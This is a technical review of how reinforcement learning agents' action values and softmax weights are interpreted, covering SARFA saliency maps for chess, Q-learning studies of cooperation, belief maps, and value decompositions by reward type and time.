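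So interfering at only the high-scoring steps was enough to do the full damage. It is less clear whether the score is a good way to choose steps, because the paper reports no comparison with the same number of steps chosen at random. An agent that takes its worst action on a quarter of all steps might do badly whichever steps they are. In a suggestive pair of examples from Pong, Lin and colleagues found that interfering at step 84, which scored above the threshold, made the agent miss the ball, while interfering at step 25, which scored below it, didn't affect the reward. A proper test would interfere at equal numbers of high-scoring, low-scoring and random steps and compare the losses.

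The average also includes both DQN agents and A3C agents, whose networks output action probabilities directly. Lin and colleagues give no separate average for the DQN agents.

Even if the score identifies decisive moments, the softmax may be unnecessary. The expected loss in return from taking the worst action once is the highest action value minus the lowest, and the softmax score can rank states differently than this difference does.

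| Action values | Highest minus lowest | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.267 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 2 | 0.680 | 0.069 |

At T = 1, the second state looks more decisive, although its worst action is only 2 below its best, compared with 10 in the first state. The first state can't score above 0.5 because two actions tie for best and share the weight. At T = 10, the order reverses. As the temperature rises further, the score approaches the raw range divided by the product of T and the number of actions, so it eventually ranks states with the same number of actions in the same order as the raw range does.

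Lin and colleagues also write that a large score implies an immediate reward. Action values can't show this, because they also count later rewards.

### Explaining a move

A saliency map marks the parts of an agent's input that matter for its choice. One can make such a map for a chess program by removing the pieces one at a time and measuring how the program's evaluation changes. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues scores each piece by how far its removal lowers the value of the chosen move. Because losing a queen makes almost every move worse, this method marks the queen as important even when the queen plays no part in the chosen move. Another method, by Greydanus and colleagues, measures the change in the state value or in the whole policy and has a similar problem.

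Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, use softmax weights to get round this, since a loss that affects all moves equally leaves the weights alone. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), scores a feature in five steps:

1. Compute P(s,â), the softmax weight of the chosen action â in the original state s.
2. Remove the feature, which gives a new state s′, and find the fall in that weight: Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â).
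3. Leave out the chosen action and compute softmax weights among the others, before and after. Call these P_rem and measure how much they have changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P_rem(s′,a) ln(P_rem(s′,a)/P_rem(s,a)).
4. Convert D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep the same weights among themselves and approaches 0 as those weights change more.
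5. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low: score = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Removing a chess piece can make some moves illegal and others legal, so the sums include only moves that are legal in both positions.

The next table applies the formula to the three-action example, where the original values are 10, 9 and 7 and the agent has chosen A.

| Effect of removing the feature | New values of A, B, C | Δp | K | Score |
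|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets worse | 7, 9, 7 | 0.599 | 1 | 0.749 |
| All three get equally worse | 7, 6, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C gets better | 10, 9, 12 | 0.591 | 0.352 | 0.441 |
| B and C get equally better | 10, 12, 10 | 0.599 | 1 | 0.749 |

The second row is the queen's case, and the score is zero as intended. In the third row, A's weight falls only because C has improved, and K reduces the score. In the fourth row, B and C improve by the same amount, and the score is exactly what it would be if A had got worse. Puri and colleagues want a low score for any feature that mainly affects the other actions, but K measures only changes in how those actions compare with one another. No formula based on softmax weights alone could separate these two cases, because the gaps between the action values are identical. With only two actions, K is always 1 and does not affect the ranking of features.

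Removing a feature can also raise the chosen action's weight. Δp is then negative, and the formula no longer gives a number in the paper's specified range of 0 to 1, so anyone implementing it has to decide how to treat such features.

The formula has no temperature, so the units of the values matter. In the main chess experiments, the values come from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead and evaluates positions heuristically. Puri and colleagues don't state the units they used. Engines commonly give evaluations in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, and the choice would change the maps drastically. If there are two moves and the better one leads by half a pawn, its weight is 0.62 when the values are in pawns. In hundredths of a pawn, the gap is 50 and the weight is about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1. On that scale, Δp would usually be close to 0 or 1, and the map would show little more than which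 pieces the engine's first choice depends on. Anyone reusing the method would first need to check the units in the released code.

### What the chess experiments tested

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles, with an average difficulty of 1800, to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the range of good club players. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

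| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with none, and much worse with the other two. (The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures.)

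The paper reports no margins of error. If the 600 attempts were evenly divided, each condition had 150, and the standard error of the 16-point advantage over no map is about 5.5 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each player made several attempts and many players tried the same puzzle. SARFA's maps probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

The softmax may not explain all of the difference between SARFA and the method of Iyer and colleagues, which uses raw values. SARFA also includes K, and the players never saw maps based on Δp alone.

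A more basic limit is that the experiment shows that the maps help people solve puzzles, not that they correctly explain the engine's choice. The engine's move in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a good map of that move works as a hint. A map that only highlighted the piece to move and its destination would also help players, whatever had determined the engine's choice.

Puri and colleagues also asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and took the majority view. SARFA's scores separated the important pieces from the rest with an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece outscores a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The AUC was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position. The full formula also did better than Δp alone, K alone, or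 the two combined by an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a minimum.

This comparison is the best evidence for the formula because it tests its parts separately. But the experts judged which pieces mattered for the correct move, and a strong engine could find that move in a different way. Stockfish is not a reinforcement learning agent, so neither chess experiment tests learned action values. The maps for learning agents, such as the chess program LeelaZero and the Go program MiniGo, are only illustrations.

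Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that removing pieces can't reveal the importance of an empty square and can produce positions that could never occur. They add that removing pieces one at a time understates the importance of pieces that can stand in for each other. If either of two rooks is enough to make a move work, removing one changes little, so both get low scores.

### A later test of the maps

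People who look at a saliency map often come up with an explanation for it, which may be wrong. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite experiments by Atrey, Clary and Jensen in which such explanations proved misleading. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore tested several methods, including SARFA, without asking anyone to interpret a map.

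Each feature on the screen, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, counted as one vote for the action for which the method gave it the highest score. The test measured how often the action with the highest vote total was the one the agent took. One version counted only features within a certain distance of the agent, and the other gave nearer features more weight.

The main competing method was occlusion, which measures how much an action's softmax weight changes when a feature is removed (Δp), without using K. The table shows how often each method reproduced the agent's action.

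| Game | Occlusion, distance limit | SARFA, distance limit | Occlusion, weighted | SARFA, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, simplified grid | 66% | 52% | 68% | 65% |
| Pac-Man, images | 40% | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| Pac-Man, images, attention-based agent | 32% | 33% | 31% | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Breakout | 46% | 34% | 33% | 23% |

Occlusion did better in eight of the ten comparisons, so K seems to have done more harm than good here, although adding it helped in the chess test. The two results may be compatible, because Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to explain the action the agent chose, whereas Chen and colleagues' test also requires sensible scores for actions the agent didn't choose.

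Chen and colleagues noticed that SARFA and occlusion gave similar results in Pac-Man when food was plentiful. When little was left, SARFA linked nearby food with directions other than the one the agent took. They suspect that K dominates the score in those positions but could not explain why.

They also tested occlusion with and without the softmax in four games, and in all four it reproduced the agent's actions more often with the softmax. This is better evidence for normalising than the chess study, because only the softmax changed. In simplified Pac-Man, the softmax made little difference for three gradient-based methods.

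No method reproduced more than 46% of actions in the image-based games, so most of the agent's behaviour there remains unexplained. According to the paper's appendix, the pre-trained Atari agents came from A3C, so the numbers that went into the softmax for those games may not have been action values. Puri and colleagues' Atari examples have the same problem.

### Cooperation and defection

Researchers who study how cooperation arises often simulate large populations of Q-learning agents that play a game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with their neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

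These studies usually read preference directly from the action values. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) states the convention that the larger an action's value in a state, the more the action is preferred. Several studies call the difference Q(s,C) − Q(s,D) the agent's "cooperation preference", where C is cooperating and D is defecting. This difference equals the log-odds of cooperation over defection at T = 1, so with two actions it carries the same information as the softmax weights.

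Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, asked whether agents cooperate more when they have more neighbours to observe. They placed 2,500 agents on a grid, each playing with 1 to 12 neighbours. Two agents each got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 0.1 and the defector got 1.1. The state was the number of neighbours who had cooperated. Each agent had its own table of values, initialised randomly between 0 and 1, and chose actions using an epsilon-greedy policy with epsilon at 0.01.

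An agent's reward was its average payoff per neighbour, so agents with many neighbours didn't have larger gaps between their action values just because they played more games.

After two million rounds, cooperation was most common when agents had three neighbours. Ku and colleagues averaged Q(s,C) − Q(s,D) over all agents, separately for each state, in populations with three and with four neighbours. The average was negative in every state, and most negative when few neighbours cooperated. But some agents had a positive difference, and their share was larger in states with more cooperating neighbours. In almost every state, that share was highest in the population with three neighbours.

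The paper uses "cooperation preference" for both the average difference and the share of agents with a positive difference. Ku and colleagues attribute the modest cooperation, even in the best case, to the negative averages. That doesn't follow from the averages alone, because the agents are epsilon-greedy, so the amount of cooperation depends on how many of them have a positive difference and not on the average size of the difference.

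Their own calculation of the cooperation rate uses the share:

probability of cooperating in state s = (share with a positive difference) × (1 − ε) + ε/2

If 30% of agents have a positive difference and ε is 0.01, the probability is 0.302. Ku and colleagues then weighted each state by how often it occurs. The states with the largest shares, where nearly all neighbours cooperate, were rare and hardly affected the total. The calculation reproduced the rise and fall of cooperation as the number of neighbours increased. It matched the simulation very closely for one neighbour and less well for two to four, where neighbouring agents' choices were correlated but the calculation assumed they weren't.

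### Three ways to combine many agents

To summarise a population in one number, a researcher can average the raw differences, average the softmax weights or count the positive differences. These methods can give opposite answers. For example, if cooperating in some state is worth 0.1 more than defecting to each of seven agents and 1 less to each of three others, the average raw difference favours defecting, but the count favours cooperating.

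| Measure | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | −0.23 | Defection |
| Average weight of cooperation, T = 1 | 0.448 | Defection |
| Average weight of cooperation, T = 0.1 | 0.512 | Cooperation |
| Share with a positive difference | 70% | Cooperation |

Epsilon-greedy agents with epsilon at 0.01 would cooperate 69.8% of the time in this state, so the count predicts their behaviour, while the average difference suggests the wrong action. The average difference instead measures how much reward the agents expect, on average, to gain or lose by cooperating once. It is meaningful only if the agents share a unit of reward and a discount factor, as Ku and colleagues' agents do.

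The average weight lies between the other two measures. At a very low temperature, every weight is close to 0 or 1, and the average approaches the share of agents with a positive difference. At a high temperature, it approaches 0.5 plus the average difference divided by 4T, so it is above 0.5 when the average difference is positive and below 0.5 when it is negative. In this example, the average weight crosses 0.5 somewhere between T = 0.1 and T = 1. The average weight is the right measure for agents that choose by softmax at the stated temperature, but there is little reason to use it for epsilon-greedy agents.

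Averaging differences makes sense for checkpoints of one agent, where most of the variation is noise, but separate agents may have learned different things. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 agents whose rewards depended on the reputation of their neighbours. Even in runs that ended in widespread cooperation, the agents split into two groups in states with few cooperators, one valuing cooperation more and the other valuing defection more. An average near zero would suggest that such a population was indifferent, even though hardly any of its members were.

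Zhao and colleagues also found values that reflected almost no learning. In runs that ended in general defection, agents rarely met a neighbourhood with many cooperators, so their values for those states barely moved from their random starting points. The average difference was negative in every state, but in the rare states the agents remained about evenly divided between positive and negative differences. An untrained population looks the same, with half of the differences positive and an average weight of 0.5. Researchers should therefore report how often agents visited each state alongside any measure of preference.

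The rewards in this study also make averages harder to interpret. Each agent's reward mixes its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, and the neighbours' share grows with their reputation. A difference of 0.1 may therefore reflect mostly personal gain for one agent and mostly gain to the neighbours for another.

Zhao and colleagues use a softmax in their theoretical model. They estimate how much more reward an agent gets by cooperating and convert this difference into a probability of cooperating, with an inverse temperature of 25. An advantage of 0.1 gives a probability of about 92%, before accounting for random exploration. They use the softmax as a smooth approximation of epsilon-greedy choice, and the temperature doesn't measure how strongly the agents prefer anything.

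Preferences in this sense can also change from round to round. In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared out equally. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed one typical agent in the state where defectors outnumbered cooperators among its neighbours. The difference between the agent's two action values changed sign repeatedly and was negative most of the time. It was positive more often with a multiplier of 3.4 than with 3.32.

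If 30% of agents have a positive difference at some moment, a fixed minority may favour cooperation, or every agent may favour it 30% of the time. Telling these apart requires following individual agents. Ku and colleagues measured how long agents kept to one action and found that, with three neighbours, they cooperated for an average of about 6 rounds in a row and defected for about 15. These averages suggest that agents switch a good deal, but don't rule out a few that never change.

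When agents have a third option, Q(s,C) − Q(s,D) no longer predicts what even a greedy agent will choose. In another version of the public goods game, for example, players can stay out and take a fixed income. A greedy agent that values cooperating above defecting, but staying out above both, will stay out. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compare defecting with staying out.

### Probability of success instead of preference

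Softmax weights compare the available actions with one another, but a person working with a robot may want to know whether an action is likely to work. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that explains a left turn by its action value of −0.181, which means nothing to someone unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. Cruz and colleagues would rather the robot report a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

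They propose three ways to estimate this probability. The first records every state and action in an episode. For each pair, it divides the number of times the robot went on to succeed by the number of times it took that action in that state. The second learns the probability alongside the action values, which needs less memory. The third applies a logarithmic transformation to the action value, relating it to the reward for completing the task.

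None of these estimates depends on the other actions available, so the probabilities don't have to add up to one. In Cruz and colleagues' example, one action has an 85% chance of success and another has a 38% chance. Softmax weights do depend on the other actions. If two actions are the only ones available and have equal values, each gets a weight of 0.5, whether both have a 90% chance of success or both have a 1% chance. Adding a duplicate of one of them would lower its weight but leave its chance of success unchanged.

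An action value is itself a probability of success when the only reward is 1 for completing the task and there is no discounting. Two actions with values of 0.85 and 0.38 would then get softmax weights of 0.615 and 0.385 at T = 1. Someone who took 0.615 for the first action's chance of success would badly underestimate it, because the actual chance is 0.85.

With discounting, an action value combines the chance of success with the time it takes. If γ is 0.9, certain success after a 20-step delay has a value of about 0.12, and so does a 12% chance of immediate success. No transformation of the action value alone can distinguish them. The third method can therefore work only in tasks where the chance of success is correlated with the time taken, for instance because a longer route gives the robot more opportunities to fail.

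Cruz and colleagues tested the methods in simulation, on two navigation tasks (one with random disturbances and one without) and a task in which a robot sorts objects using camera images. They used the first method as the baseline and reported that the other two gave similar results, measured by correlation and mean squared error.

The baseline can be out of date, because it counts every episode since training began. Suppose the robot succeeds on half of the first 100 occasions when it takes some action, and on all of the next 100 because its later choices have improved. The recorded probability is 75%, although the action now always leads to success. To know what the robot can do now, a user needs a probability based on recent episodes, after training has settled.

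## Why the weights do not show which outcome the agent expects

An action value combines every future the agent might meet into one total, and very different futures can have the same total. Without discounting, six rewards of 1 add up to the same total as a single reward of 6. The softmax uses only these totals, so agents with the same action values get the same weights even if they expect different futures.

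### The coin and the exit

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a coin and an exit. Taking the coin or leaving by the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The right door leads to an empty room, where the task ends without a reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Two greedy agents have learned the exact values. Taking the coin and leaving by the exit are each worth 1, so going left is worth 0.9, while going right is worth 0. At T = 1, going left has a weight of 0.711 for both agents. They differ only in how they break ties, so both always go left, but then one takes the coin and the other leaves by the exit.

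In this sense, an agent "expects" the future that its policy leads to, according to what it has learned. The weights in the hall don't show that future, and neither do the weights in the left room, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for both agents. Replacing the softmax with another formula wouldn't help, because the two agents have identical tables of values, and any calculation on them gives identical results.

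### The argument from tied routes

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this problem has no general solution. In their example, an agent starts in state s0 and can move up to s1 or down to s2, with no reward for either move. From s1, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From s2, these rewards are reversed. Without discounting, both actions in s0 have a value of 2.

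The value of s0 is 2 whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. Any method that infers the agent's expected route from this value alone would therefore give the same answer in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them. Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that when several optimal policies exist, nobody can recover the expected future from the values after training. They conclude that a program has to collect this information while the agent learns.

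The theorem is worded too strongly. It covers every environment with more than one optimal policy, but in some of these the optimal policies all lead to the same outcome, as when two buttons both take the coin. The theorem's example does show that no method can work in every environment.

The example is also less ambiguous than it looks. If a researcher knows the layout and asks about one action, such as going up from s0, she can work out the rest of the route, because going up again earns 2 and going down earns only 1. The coin-and-exit case avoids this weakness because the tie comes after the action in question. Yau and colleagues mention longer chains, in which several later states could contribute to the same action value.

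### What a researcher can still recover

The ambiguity doesn't depend on a tie. Suppose the left room contained only a coin in one agent's maze and only an exit in the other's. Each maze would have a single optimal policy, but the two tables of values would still be identical. Someone who knew which maze each agent had learned in could say what it expected. When every state has a unique best action, the values determine the greedy policy and a description of the environment determines where that policy leads, so the theorem doesn't apply to a researcher who has both.

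She may not even need a full description. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation behind Q-learning to find the next state. If an action always leads to the same state s′ and earns an immediate reward r, then

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r)/γ.

In the hall, going left is worth 0.9 and earns nothing immediately. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 shows that the next state must be worth 1, and only the left room has that value. Repeating the calculation for each later action traces the agent's route until more than one state has the calculated value. In small simulated problems with accurate values, the method found the correct next state for every state and action.

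The method requires known rewards, a known discount factor, actions without random results, and a different value for every state. Even when the optimal policy is unique, two states can have the same value, such as two rooms in different parts of a maze. Learned values also contain errors. Adamczyk proves that the next state remains identifiable if every value is accurate to within δ/(2/γ + 2), where δ is the smallest difference between the values of two states. In the hall example, δ is 0.1, so the guarantee holds for errors below about 0.024. A video game has so many possible screens that some will have almost the same value, so the guarantee allows almost no error.

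Values for several tasks in the same environment can narrow down the possible next states, because the true one has to fit all of them. *World Value Functions* (2022) infers next states from the values an agent has learned for many goals. Some inferred states were wrong where the values were far from optimal, but the method still worked in practice when it considered only neighbouring states.

A researcher with a simulator can let the agent take the action and watch what follows. This also shows what an agent does when values are tied. One of the agents in the hall goes on to take the coin, and the other leaves. If an agent breaks ties at random, repeated runs show how often it takes each route. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only what someone can infer from the values alone.

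A simulation shows what would happen now, but the agent may have learned to expect something else. Suppose someone removes the coin after training. In the simulator, the coin-taking agent goes left and finds no coin, but its value for going left still includes the reward for taking one. So an explanation of why it went left has to mention the missing coin. Yau and colleagues list other causes of such mismatches, including biased learning methods and the way an agent reuses stored experience. These cases are the best reason to record the agent's expectations during training.

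### Belief maps

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to store a belief map, H(s,a), alongside each action value. The map has an entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry estimates how many times the agent will visit that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ per step. (A similar device, the successor representation, dates from 1993, but its purpose was to help agents learn when their environment changes.)

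Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s,a), the program also updates the map:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α × (1_{s,a} + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a))

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the action with the highest value in the next state s′, and 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by 1_{s,a}.

The table shows the finished maps for going left in the hall.

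| State and action | Reward | Coin-taking agent's map | Exit-taking agent's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, go left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left room, take the coin | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left room, leave by the exit | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum of reward × entry | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The maps differ, but multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the same action value, 0.9, in both cases.

Yau and colleagues call a map consistent with the action values if this calculation reproduces them. They prove that the two stay consistent after every update if both start at zero. At the start, the calculation gives zero for every action, which matches the action values. Each update then moves the value and the map the same fraction of the way towards their targets. The targets also agree, because they use the same next action and entries that were already consistent. The proof requires each reward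 to depend only on the state and the action. If the map starts with random numbers instead, it may not reproduce the values at first, but they say it will eventually converge to the true visit counts.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a map is right. Both maps in the table reproduce 0.9, so both would pass the check even if swapped. We can trust a map because the program built it from the same experience, and the same choices of next action, as the values.

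The guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, because neural networks start with random parameters. Yau and colleagues train a second network to produce the map and report that it works well in their experiments. They also warn that such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

### What the experiments showed

The experiments used three standard test problems. One was a simplified blackjack in which the player can only take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). The reward for sticking depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. This made each reward depend only on the state and the action.

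After 500,000 games, the map for hitting with a total of 10 against a dealer showing 7 showed the agent continuing to hit until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20, as one would expect when so many cards count as 10.

Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored games and played too cautiously, sticking early. When the player had 7 and the dealer showed 5, the map for hitting showed that the poorly trained agent overestimated its chance of going bust. Softmax weights could have shown that it was reluctant to hit, but not why. Simulating real games would have shown how often it actually went bust rather than how often it had learned to expect that outcome. The paper illustrates this with a single starting hand and doesn't report how often the maps correctly diagnose a fault.

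In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 combinations, so the agent could not distinguish between slightly different starting points. The game has no randomness, so a simulation from one exact starting point always produces the same movement. The belief map was more spread out than the simulation, which Yau and colleagues attribute to the agent's coarse view of its starting point. The two can differ without either being wrong, because the simulation uses one exact starting point while the map covers starting points the agent can't tell apart. The maps reproduced the stored action values up to rounding error.

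In the taxi game, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible routes overlapping, and these narrowed to the shortest path as the taxi approached its goal. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one showed how the expected routes differed. In one state, the two actions led to separate but equally good routes, which is the ambiguity in the theorem. In another, the worse action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. A deep Q-learning agent gave similar but fuzzier results.

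These are all small problems, and the size of the maps is a serious obstacle for larger ones. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so the agent stores 3,000 action values. A full map for each value has 3,000 entries, which makes 9 million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a limited set of human concepts instead, such as whether a knight will be pinned in chess, but they didn't test this.

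Belief maps also lose some information because their entries are averages. Without discounting, entries of 0.5 for a coin and 0.5 for a key could mean that the agent always gets exactly one of them, or that it gets both half the time and neither otherwise.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A less detailed record may be enough if the designer can name the kinds of reward that matter. As Yau and colleagues describe it, a 2019 method by Juozapaitis and colleagues splits the reward into types and compares actions by how much of each type the agent expects. The agent learns a separate value for each type, and these values add up to the ordinary action value as long as they are all based on the same later actions.

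If coins and exits are separate types of reward, going left is worth 0.9 in coins and 0 in exits to the coin-taking agent, but 0 in coins and 0.9 in exits to the other, which is enough to tell them apart. If both rewards count as "points", going left is worth 0.9 points to either agent, and splitting the value by reward type doesn't distinguish them.

The method also shows trade-offs that a single weight hides. Suppose action A's value of 10 consists of 13 from coins and −3 from fuel costs, while action B's value of 9 comes entirely from coins. At T = 1, the log-odds of A over B are 1. Coins contribute 4 to this and fuel contributes −3, so the agent's mild preference for A combines a large gain with a large cost. (Softmax weights don't divide up in this way.)

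The split doesn't show when the agent expects a reward or which of several coins it is heading for. It also omits anything that carries no reward. If the agent breaks a vase on its way to the coin and the designer set no penalty for this, no component of the value will reflect the damage. A belief map can include the vase's condition if the states record whether it is intact.

### Splitting the value by time

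In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split the action value by time instead. Their network outputs the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one total for all later steps. These outputs add up to the action value.

In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

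| Route | Expected discounted reward at each step | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 3.52 |

At T = 1, the weights are 0.435 for going up and 0.565 for going down. They suggest a mild preference for going down but don't show the reason, which is that the agent gets the same 4 points sooner that way.

Different parts can add up to the same total, so the total doesn't determine the parts. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the outputs to match Q-learning's usual target, the individual outputs didn't converge to the right values, so they had to give each output its own target.

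They then retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games to predict rewards in this way, and the new agents approached the original scores. In Space Invaders, an agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and in Breakout every 15. Training clipped the rewards in these games to at most 1, so an undiscounted expected reward of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of a reward at that step.

In Seaquest, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing for a step, but the predictions for the two actions then became the same. A softmax weight near 0.5 could not have shown that the agent expected to fire a moment later if it waited.

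Timing doesn't separate the two agents in the hall, however. Both expect nothing immediately and a discounted reward of 0.9 at the next step.

### Can people use these explanations?

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) tested whether people could tell from an explanation what an agent had been trained to do. Towers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life. A hundred participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each type of explanation received 400 answers, and guessing would give 25% correct.

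| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of similar past situations | 53.0% |
| Written summary of expected rewards over time | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the summaries from the agents' predicted rewards. Participants given these summaries did better than guessing largely because of one goal. They identified the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, in 51 of 101 answers. For the other three goals, they were right in 89 of 299 answers, or about 30%. Knowing when rewards would arrive did little to help participants work out what the rewards were for.

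SARFA had helped players solve chess puzzles, but participants who used it here did no better than guessing. They had to work out what the agent was trying to achieve, not just which move was best. Videos worked best, perhaps because they showed events and not just quantities of reward. Even so, participants often confused the dot-eating agent with the one that ate energy pills and ghosts.

Participants' average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.16). Towers relied on participants' ratings in an earlier survey of video explanations, but now concludes that such ratings show which explanations people like rather than which ones work.

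### Naming events as well as times

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of named events at each future step. If each event has a fixed reward, multiplying the probabilities by the rewards gives the expected reward at each step. The discounted sum of these expected rewards is the action value, excluding any rewards after the last predicted step. For the coin-taking agent in the hall, this method would give the coin a probability of 1 at the next step and the exit a probability of 0.

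One test of the explanation involved a taxi that burns fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. The explanation showed that the agent's plan changed when the taxi had 9 units of fuel instead of 10. With 10 units, the taxi would probably collect its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and deliver them after 9 or 10. With 9, it would probably refuel first and not collect the passenger until at least step 18.

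In another state, the agent's best action gave it about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at the sixth step. The agent expected this outcome in the statistical sense, but was not aiming for it.

The predictions were accurate on average but occasionally far off. For actions the agent chose, the largest error in a predicted probability was typically between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it didn't choose, the largest error reached 0.78 for one event, so comparisons with rejected actions need particular care.

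The method also requires naming the events in advance. And because Ruggeri and colleagues trained their predictors after the policy, using further experience in the environment, the probabilities describe what the policy would lead to, and not necessarily the experience from which the agent learned its values. If someone had removed the coin between the two stages of training, the predictors would predict no coin.

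### Which features influence the value

Other explanations concern the agent's present situation instead of its future. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) measures how much each feature of the current state, such as a vehicle's speed, influences the agent. Shapley values divide credit among contributors by averaging the difference each one makes when it joins, over every possible order of joining.

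The paper illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. In an explanation of an agent, features take the place of parties, and the calculation compares the results when different features are known and the rest are hidden.

Beechey and colleagues apply this separately to the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour (such as the reward it collects), and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often confused the three. The distinction matters for the queen that plays no part in the chosen chess move, because the queen strongly influences the predicted values but not the choice.

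None of these influences identifies the future event behind a prediction. The two agents in the hall have identical action values in every state, so any feature has the same influence on both agents' predictions, as long as the calculation treats hidden features the same way. The result might show that seeing the left door open raises the value of going left, but not whether the agent will take the coin or leave.

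Measuring how features influence the rewards predicted for different future steps gives a little more detail. In Breakout, Towers and colleagues found that the ball mattered most for the reward predicted for the next step, while the remaining bricks mattered more for the reward predicted 40 steps ahead. This links parts of the screen to nearer and more distant rewards, but a person still has to know that those rewards come from breaking bricks.

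## What a claim about intention needs beyond a weight

An agent can expect an outcome without acting for its sake, as the taxi did when it took a 50% risk of running out of fuel. So even a full account of what the agent expects, such as a belief map, doesn't show which outcomes it acted to bring about. Some researchers still treat action values as a kind of will. Others define intention in terms of particular outcomes, and applying their definitions requires evidence that the weights don't contain.

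### Action values as a will

Rehn treats action values as a will because they alone determine what a greedy agent does. We usually think of the will as what determines a person's actions.

He uses this idea to explain what people mean when they call a choice free. He measures the entropy of the softmax weights in bits, which is at most 1 for two options. Suppose you are sitting on a lawn and someone asks you to raise your left arm. Nothing depends on it, so the weights are equal and the entropy is 1 bit. Then suppose someone threatens to push you off a cliff unless you raise your arm. If raising it has a weight of 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. You could physically keep your arm down in both cases, but most people would call only the choice on the lawn free.

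One objection is that a diner can feel free while firmly preferring meatballs to herring. Rehn replies that the difference between two decent meals is small compared with the stakes on the cliff, so the diner's weights are still fairly even.

Rehn sets aside the problem that softmax depends on the scale of the values. At T = 1, a gap of 1 between two options gives an entropy of 0.84 bits, but if all the rewards were ten times larger, the same choice would give 0.0007 bits, so the number of bits means little by itself. His argument largely holds anyway, because it only needs to compare the choice on the cliff with the one on the lawn. With two options, the choice with the larger gap has the lower entropy at every temperature, so the choice on the cliff always comes out as less free.

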